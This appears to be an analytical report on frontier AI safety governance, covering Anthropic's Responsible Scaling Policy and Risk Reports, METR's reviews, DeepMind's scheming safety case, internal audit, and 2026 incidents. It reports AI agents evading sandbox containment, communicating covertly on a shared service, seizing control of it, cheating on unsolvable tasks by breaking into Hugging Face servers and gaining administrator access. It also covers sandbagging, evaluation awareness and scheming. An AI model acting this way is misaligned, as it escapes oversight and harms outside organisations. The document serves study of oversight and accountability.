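The first version of the policy required comprehensive evaluations every three months. Anthropic reviewed its first year in October 2024 and found that its latest round had been three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. A fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training, would also trigger a new assessment.

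Anthropic's decision to double the time allowed after missing a deadline by three days invites suspicion, but the same self-review contains some support for the company's explanation. Several evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make many attempts and keeping the best one. Repeating these tests every three months would have produced recent results that still understated what the models could do.

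The self-review found two further lapses. The team had replaced some of its autonomy tests without updating the policy, as the policy arguably required. In one area, the evaluations were not designed to show the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for, and Anthropic had no technique that could predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its own compliance.

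Anthropic went much further towards flexibility in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

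The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, charged that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic defends the change in the policy, arguing that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued, it argues, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a reason to doubt that a lone pause would make the world safer. But Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, and it could have kept the commitment until it did, since it was always free to revise the policy.

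Anthropic still commits to delaying development under two conditions. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. It may also pause in other circumstances, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

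If a test result exceeded a threshold, the earlier policy required Anthropic to have a given set of safeguards or stop. Since the rewrite, Anthropic's executives weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and publish their reasoning, so it matters much more that someone competent checks that reasoning.

### METR's first three reviews

METR had begun checking Anthropic's reasoning before the first Risk Report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) says it showed METR and an internal stress-testing team all the redacted text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The evidence mostly ran to 20 August 2025,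 almost ten weeks before the date of METR's review, 28 October. METR considered the exercise much closer to rigorous outside scrutiny than earlier work, but doubted that the methods would hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

Anthropic had promised similar reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, noting that it was becoming difficult to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for automated research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of this report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and thought the first generally presented its evidence clearly. METR also used evidence that Anthropic had not supplied, including its own estimate of the length of software tasks that Opus 4.6 can complete and early results from unreleased tests. A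 reviewer that has only the developer's evidence can check the argument but is unlikely to discover that the evidence is wrong.

The third review was the most critical. It covered Anthropic's argument in the February Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Each of the 16 answers is worth more than six percentage points, so the treatment of one blank matters. Colleagues who use the same model for similar work may also make the same mistakes in judging it.

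METR still agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, some of it non-public, but thought the argument in the original public report was inadequate. This matters for the next cycle because a company that keeps using a poor method will not notice when its conclusion stops being correct.

METR (2026) published two versions of this review in May. The first covered the report as Anthropic originally wrote it, and the second took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR committed to publishing another update if the actual changes differed from those it expected in a way that affected its opinion. Both versions have an appendix explaining how they differ, which leaves a record of the criticism even after Anthropic has corrected the report.

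### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. Its coverage date is 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the maximum gap allowed. The 186-page report deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment sets out eight claims. They deal with misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each of these three sources, Anthropic breaks the expected harm into three factors:

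expected harm = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the harm expected if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. If *p* is 1 per cent and *u* is 10 per cent, the expected harm is one-thousandth of *h*. If the safeguards did not work at all, the expected harm would be ten times as large.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the formula as accounting but doubts that anyone can measure its factors. The objection is strongest for misalignment that appears across many situations. If a model had this fault and nobody had noticed, Anthropic's monitoring would already have failed, so the monitoring is a poor reason to expect a low value of *u*. Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret, because in tests they are bad at hiding their actions and at complex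 reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but it raised the rating because it had become less certain of them. This is a reasonable response to an incident that the argument did not predict, even if nobody can say exactly which claim the incident disproves.

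Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It described the draft as largely faithful but one part as more reassuring than the full record justified. It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about alignment, and that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published on schedule.

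A Claude model assessing the risk from Claude models cannot count as independent. Its criticisms are still useful where people can check them against the records, and it could search far more of those records in 24 minutes than a human reviewer could.

The August report also disclosed a model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and has no plans to release. It scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's index of general capability, with a wide margin of error. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release. Developers usually publish system cards only for models they release, so without a rule that covers internal models, outsiders might not have known that Model 2 existed.

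Anthropic had changed two thresholds since February. One covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, but since May it has applied to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic said that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it has in mind. Thresholds can be badly worded, but when a company rewrites one that its models may be about to cross, readers cannot easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making an excuse. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to modify any threshold that a model crosses in a way they consider harmless, and wants them to have to give something up before they do so.

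### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

The most serious disclosure in August was that a safeguard against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Anthropic's models and give feedback on them. The safeguard consists of classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that could help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic had believed the classifiers were working, but they did not run on these platforms from May 2025, when the company first released models with them, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could have stopped a would-be attacker.

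The cause was a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It switched off blocking and logging, so the system didn't stop dangerous conversations or pass records of them to anyone. As with the broken counter in the coding-agent example, nobody could therefore infer anything about the contractors' behaviour from the lack of alerts. Regularly sending a forbidden test request through the contractors' platform would probably have exposed the fault within weeks.

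The normal logs could not have revealed the gap, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened. In April 2026, the month the gap ended, an outside tip alerted the company to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and had used it for work nobody had assigned them. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, which was running without the blocking filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

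Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people had sent during the eleven months for signs of misuse. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had either harmless or harmful purposes.

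Reading flagged transcripts shows how many false alarms the scan raised, but not how many dangerous conversations it missed. To estimate the misses, staff would need to read a random sample of conversations the scan had not flagged, or plant known examples and count how many it caught. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also concedes that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

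Anthropic then corrected an assessment in its February *Risk Report* (2026), which had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low without considering the contractor platforms as a possible route to harm. The company now thinks the rating should have been low rather than very low. Repeating February's tests would not have revealed this error, because they did not cover these platforms. As with the coding agent that read a web page, the mistake was an assumption about where the danger could come from.

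Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed position after reading this one, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. But outside readers cannot easily verify this kind of honesty, since they know only about the failures that Anthropic found and chose to publish.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic describes its current safeguards in its Risk Reports and sets public goals for improving them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which version 3.0 of the policy introduced. The goals cover security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Anthropic does not treat them as firm commitments, but it promises to grade its progress openly and not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. It archives completed and changed goals, so readers can compare results with the original wording.

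Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* covers one goal from its announcement to its recorded completion. In February 2026, the company set out to develop an in-house method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. By 1 January 2027, the method was to match or exceed the combined abilities of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The goal covered only filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed and said it would judge the result in a report comparing its own findings with those from the bounty. It then built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran between 20 April and 11 September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October.

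Because Anthropic had chosen the comparison in advance, it could not pick a favourable measure at the end. It still had to decide which set of findings was more substantial overall, and it graded its own work. Readers learn less about safety from other goals. In April, Anthropic marked one as complete because it had launched several ambitious security research projects. The launch was easy to confirm but did not mean that Anthropic's security had improved. Anthropic then replaced this goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

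The roadmap of 19 October includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic reasons that rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough if research is moving too quickly.

### The automated-research threshold and the next review

The pace of research also determines when Anthropic has to accept an external review. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that the idea has been hard to put into a usable form. The threshold is now met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. For the second condition to count, automation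 must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power triples and training becomes three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement in total. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The policy does not treat doubling researchers' productivity as doubling the rate of progress, because twice as much work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

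In the August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July, though METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

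No measurement of research progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR estimated in a wider study published the same day that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A sharp threshold doesn't suit such an uncertain quantity, and Anthropic might do better to set a lower one that triggers external review early.

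METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and how confident it was, but they cannot retrace most of its reasoning.

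On 10 November, five days after these publications, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. In a system card dated the day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which is odd because part of the policy depends on this threshold. The policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4 as the current policy (Anthropic, 2026).

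Under that version, it is unclear whether the next Risk Report must have an external review. The rule applies when Anthropic concludes that a *model* has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic based its November conclusion on the expected pace of progress. Read strictly, the rule may not apply until Anthropic has a model it believes qualifies. However, the policy also says that the threshold is meant to define which models are highly capable, and Anthropic's plan for its own conduct at this stage includes Risk Reports reviewed by at least one independent expert party.

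METR's autumn review does not settle the matter because it covered one part of the August report and appeared 12 weeks after publication. A full review must cover every part, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. The Trust could remove the doubt by requesting an external review, but had not done so when the August report came out. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

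## Google DeepMind's safety case and the proposal for internal audit

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case about one kind of risk from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The risk was scheming, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. The researchers argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme successfully, which is an inability argument like the cyber template described earlier. They did not try to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been much harder.

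A group of outsiders reviewed the case and published its findings in April 2026. The group worked almost entirely from public documents, whereas METR had seen non-public evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

### The two abilities a scheming model would need

Google DeepMind reasons that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled people and had at least basic situational awareness, which is the ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment. If that is right, the company only has to show that the model lacks one of these abilities.

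Google DeepMind uses published research and a comparison with employees to argue that both abilities are necessary. It says ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It uses five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short, and has released the tests so that others can run them.

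Having two routes to the same conclusion makes the case more robust only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose the stealth results and the awareness results each have a one in ten chance of being misleading. If the errors were independent, both sets would be misleading one time in a hundred. But a model that recognised the tests and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, would make both sets misleading. If sandbagging were the main source of error, the chance that both were wrong would be close to one in ten.

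### What the outside reviewers found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They belong to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped develop. Under this method, a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion.

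Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not agree too early. The team then drew its own model of the system, traced routes to severe harm, checked each step of the argument and wrote three "counter-cases" against its most important parts. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to offset the developer's bias in its own favour. Their findings are therefore reasons to doubt the case rather than an estimate of how dangerous the model was.

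The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. They applied the standard for a deployment decision because the documentation published with Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case. That standard is demanding for what may have been a research paper, and the reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. But readers of the documentation could easily have taken the case as a justification for deploying the model.

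The case does not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It also does not explain whether "internal deployment" means use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers divide the system into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who review the output. Google DeepMind's tests cover only one of these, the language model. A model with a memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions, which a test confined to one session would miss.

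The comparison with employees also rests on little evidence. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which ordinary oversight had let severe harm through. Two such cases were faulty software releases, and neither involved exceptional skill at concealment. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

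Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both that loss and the CrowdStrike outage were accidents, while the safety case is mainly about deception. The CrowdStrike outage is still a problem for Google DeepMind's argument, because checks that can miss an accidental error with such large effects may also miss a deliberate error that looks accidental.

The tests provided less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are versions of one problem, in which the model has to realise that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the safety case and two others were weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions 35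 to 56 per cent of the time without being detected. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, and weak support for the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use.

Google DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end that coverage sooner. Meanwhile, developers are trying to make models better at planning and at understanding their situation because these abilities are useful to customers, but they would also undermine the case. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to act on it. This review is dated 27 April 2026, more than six months after the four months ended.

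### Google DeepMind's position and its revised framework

Google DeepMind had a small part in the review. Phuong clarified the main claim before the project started, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The claim covers all severe harm from a misaligned model, although the paper's argument covers only scheming. The reviewers understand that the company chose the broad wording on purpose because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whatever the model's aims.

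The company had also listed several of the objections itself, acknowledging that models might sandbag, that its comparison scores came from very few people and that staff might trust an AI system more than they would a colleague. It still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues reply that it did not estimate how much risk remains given these objections, or explain why that risk was acceptable.

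Google DeepMind has since changed its rules on misalignment. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) included misalignment thresholds "for illustration only" and did not link them to any criteria for accepting risk. Version 3.1 (2026), published ten days before the date of the review, has a working threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this threshold when Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google must then assess the misalignment risk periodically and take account of high-risk uses inside the company.

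The new threshold requires only enough stealth to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which is a lower bar than matching the stealth of the most skilled people. However, Google requires a safety case only at its higher "critical" thresholds. A member of GovAI also objects, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that the new threshold's definition is vague and that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

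Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, which system and setting it covers, and what would invalidate it. Reviewers should receive the developer's analysis of how harm could occur, along with sample logs, and should be able to run their own tests where possible. A developer that withholds evidence should disclose that the evidence exists and explain its role in the argument. Barrett and colleagues also want several rounds of discussion between developers and reviewers. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents, instead of spending much of their time reconstructing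 them.

### Evidence about a product and evidence about an organisation

One of the counter-cases applies to every developer. Barrett and colleagues argue that test results alone can never justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. Test results are evidence about a product, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the processes and the organisation behind it.

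The reviewers identify four ways a safety case built only on test results can fail. The developer may change the model after testing it. The test software may be faulty, or a model that staff use to write code may have tampered with it. Managers under commercial pressure may overrule people who raise concerns. Staff may lack the necessary skills, or may not learn from incidents because they fear blame.

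There are statistical and practical reasons to take this seriously. Safety engineers typically want systems that could cause severe harm to have around a one in a billion probability of failure. By the formula used earlier for the coding agent, testers would need about three billion trials in a row without a failure to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The practical reason is that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons could have passed every test and still provided no protection on its contractor platforms.

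The word "never" is still too strong, because a model that is plainly incapable of something remains incapable of it in a badly run company. Evidence about the organisation becomes important when a model is close to a dangerous threshold, since the decision then depends on how hard the testers tried and whether they tested the version now in use.

Evidence about an organisation can be misleading too. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not patched the known vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. AI developers also have nothing comparable to the decades of accident investigations that aviation regulators can use to decide which practices to require. Demanding organisational evidence could therefore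 produce more of the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case, unless someone checks what people actually do.

Google has published little that would allow such a check. Google DeepMind (2025) said that a corporate governance body reviews each safety case before general release. The governance section of the 2026 framework is a single paragraph in which Google states that it has allocated responsibilities and escalation procedures. As the GovAI member points out, Google does not explain there who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. Google also promises to assess at least once a year whether it is following the framework, but does not say in that passage who carries out the assessments.

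### Who owns a risk, who oversees it and who audits both

Internal audit is one way to obtain this evidence. In corporate governance, an internal audit team evaluates how well a company manages its risks and reports to the board of directors. Schuett (2023) made the general argument for such a team in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, and Gomez and colleagues worked out how it might operate. Their paper came from the same Arcadia Impact taskforce as the review of Google DeepMind's case, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if separate groups had written them.

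Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk according to the Three Lines Model. The people who build and run a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as security and compliance support and monitor them, and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and stay out of daily operations.

At Anthropic, this would have made the engineers who ran the contractor platforms responsible for the risk of running them without filters. A risk team would have asked those engineers for proof that the filters worked on every platform. An auditor would then have asked the risk team for that proof and checked a few platforms directly.

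Reporting to the board matters because most directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that assessment. At Anthropic, by contrast, internal criticism of a Risk Report reaches the board through the executives.

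Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors, so these associations do not prove that the auditors caused the better results.

### What the auditors would examine and how often

Gomez and colleagues want the chief audit executive to propose an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board to approve it. International auditing standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Updating the plan takes little work compared with doing the audits, so they treat periodic updates as the minimum for an AI developer.

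Like Brundage and colleagues, the paper matches the timing of audits to how quickly things change. It suggests annual audits of how a company makes release decisions, with automated checks on access controls and logs in between. It reserves half-yearly or quarterly audits for the riskiest questions about a model's abilities or filters. After an unexpected incident, auditors could do a focused review in six to eight weeks.

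Major models have been appearing about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. With annual audits, a developer that kept up this pace would release about three models between audits. More frequent audits would take more time from the safety staff who run the tests. The paper's sample plan allows 100 days of work to audit tests of a model's cyber abilities, another 100 for its filters and 80 for the company's response to incidents.

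Gomez and colleagues also list checks an auditor could make, and several address the gaps that Barrett and colleagues describe.

| Gap in a case based only on tests | What an internal auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The model may have changed since the tests | Whether the tested and deployed versions match, using a cryptographic fingerprint of the files |
| The test results may be wrong | Whether testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities |
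| Commercial pressure may override safety | Whether the safety framework has ever stopped or changed a release, and whether any release went ahead despite unresolved concerns |
| The company may not learn from incidents | Whether past incidents led to changes in models, safeguards or policies |

These checks are harder to pass with paperwork than a check that a policy exists. If a safety framework has never changed a decision, either every model has been comfortably safe or the framework has little influence. An auditor can read the records to find out which.

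The paper includes an invented finding to show what the board would receive. An auditor discovers that the company deletes the conversations surrounding an incident before investigators can study them. The report rates the problem as medium risk and recommends keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. It includes the managers' reply, names the security team as responsible for the fix, and gives a due date. The auditors later check that the team has fixed the problem.

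### Independence, scarce expertise and secrets

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own staff know the systems and can follow up problems over several years, but outsiders may object that the company is checking its own work. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, although it may also want to sell the company other services. The British bank Monzo began by outsourcing all its internal audit work in 2018, then combined the two approaches, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house. Gomez and colleagues favour employing a chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists.

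Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal audit. The usual protections are reporting directly to the board, being separate from product teams and having pay that does not depend on releases. These help an auditor resist managers, but they help little if the board wants the release as much as the managers do.

Expertise is a more immediate constraint. Auditors with a background in computer security can examine access controls and logs, and audits of governance rely mainly on interviews and documents. But judging whether a test of dangerous abilities is any good requires skills that few people have, and many of those people already work for the developers. Engineers could move into audit after a waiting period, so that they do not assess controls they have just designed. Outside specialists could fill some gaps, but organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test developers'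 models and would need to avoid auditing a process that relies on their own results.

Auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to information, which is dangerous when the information includes a model's weights. Gomez and colleagues propose that general auditors see policies and records, while a few technical evaluators examine the most sensitive material in a sealed computing environment from which they cannot export data. OpenAI set a precedent by giving Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If auditors cannot see enough, they should give only "limited assurance" and explain how the restrictions affect their conclusions.

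Access is also the strongest argument for internal auditors. Barrett and colleagues had to guess what Google DeepMind meant by "internal deployment", while an internal auditor could have looked up which teams were using the model and with what permissions. But the auditor's report would go to the board, and the public might never see it. An audit of procedures also could not settle whether a scheming model really needs to be as stealthy as the most skilled people. Open criticism from outside the company is more likely to answer that scientific question.

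It is unclear whether any frontier developer has such a function today. Using public information available in 2024, Schuett concluded that the leading developers did not seem to have one, though they might have one under another name. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance, company-wide controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but they do not have to use internal audit. Internal audit is standard in listed companies, so the large ones that develop AI probably have internal auditors already. It is not publicly known whether those auditors examine tests for scheming or biological weapons as well as accounts and computer security.

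## How OpenAI and Anthropic acted on the agent incidents of 2026

An internal auditor could check whether past incidents had led a company to change anything. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had serious incidents in which AI agents in cybersecurity tests broke into the computer systems of outside organisations that no person had chosen as targets. Both companies then stopped some of their work and published accounts of the incidents. OpenAI's account is detailed enough to show who knew what before the work stopped.

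### Warnings inside OpenAI

Developers test how well a model can attack software by having it attack practice systems inside a sandbox. They switch off some of the usual safeguards so that the results reflect the model's full ability. Many of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, both in training and in these tests. In May 2026, some of them began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet.

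The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data.

| Date | Evidence | Who had it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Did not get the warning to the leaders who later needed it |
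| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call response staff | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service, which had stopped working | Incident responders | Took it offline, repaired it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The public, including OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
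| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then signs of a link to Hugging Face | Security responders, then executives | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face and disclosed OpenAI's role on 21 July |

The staff who investigated the June alert worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders of the next response did not know about the board. At least two groups at OpenAI therefore had the key evidence, but the people who decided when to restart the tests did not.

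OpenAI decided to restart on 7 July because it had repaired the weaknesses it had found. By the next day, the agents had found another way to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not yet understood what the agents' behaviour meant for containment and alignment. It had good evidence that it had fixed particular weaknesses, but no evidence that the agents would stop looking for new ones.

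Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to their test tasks ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI already had some evidence about the cause in its test results. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident. When agents could not solve a task legitimately, they kept trying riskier methods, so a routine check for tasks that no model had solved might have removed much of the pressure to cheat.

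### What OpenAI stopped and what it required before restarting

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym throughout the company on 20 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family and had locked away the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still in use and shut it down, so a complete stop took nine days. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt every test of a given type across the company.

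On 7 August, OpenAI judged that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its Preparedness Framework. It voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. However, another unreleased model from the same family gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

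On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold on 26 August.

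OpenAI reviewed its other research case by case before letting it resume. Work that runs untrusted code now needs a stronger sandbox and network controls designed so that one failure does not open a route to the internet. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test, automated monitors must also read its written reasoning and check its actions. For Astra, this applies to any use of tools. OpenAI gave safety research first priority for moving to the new systems.

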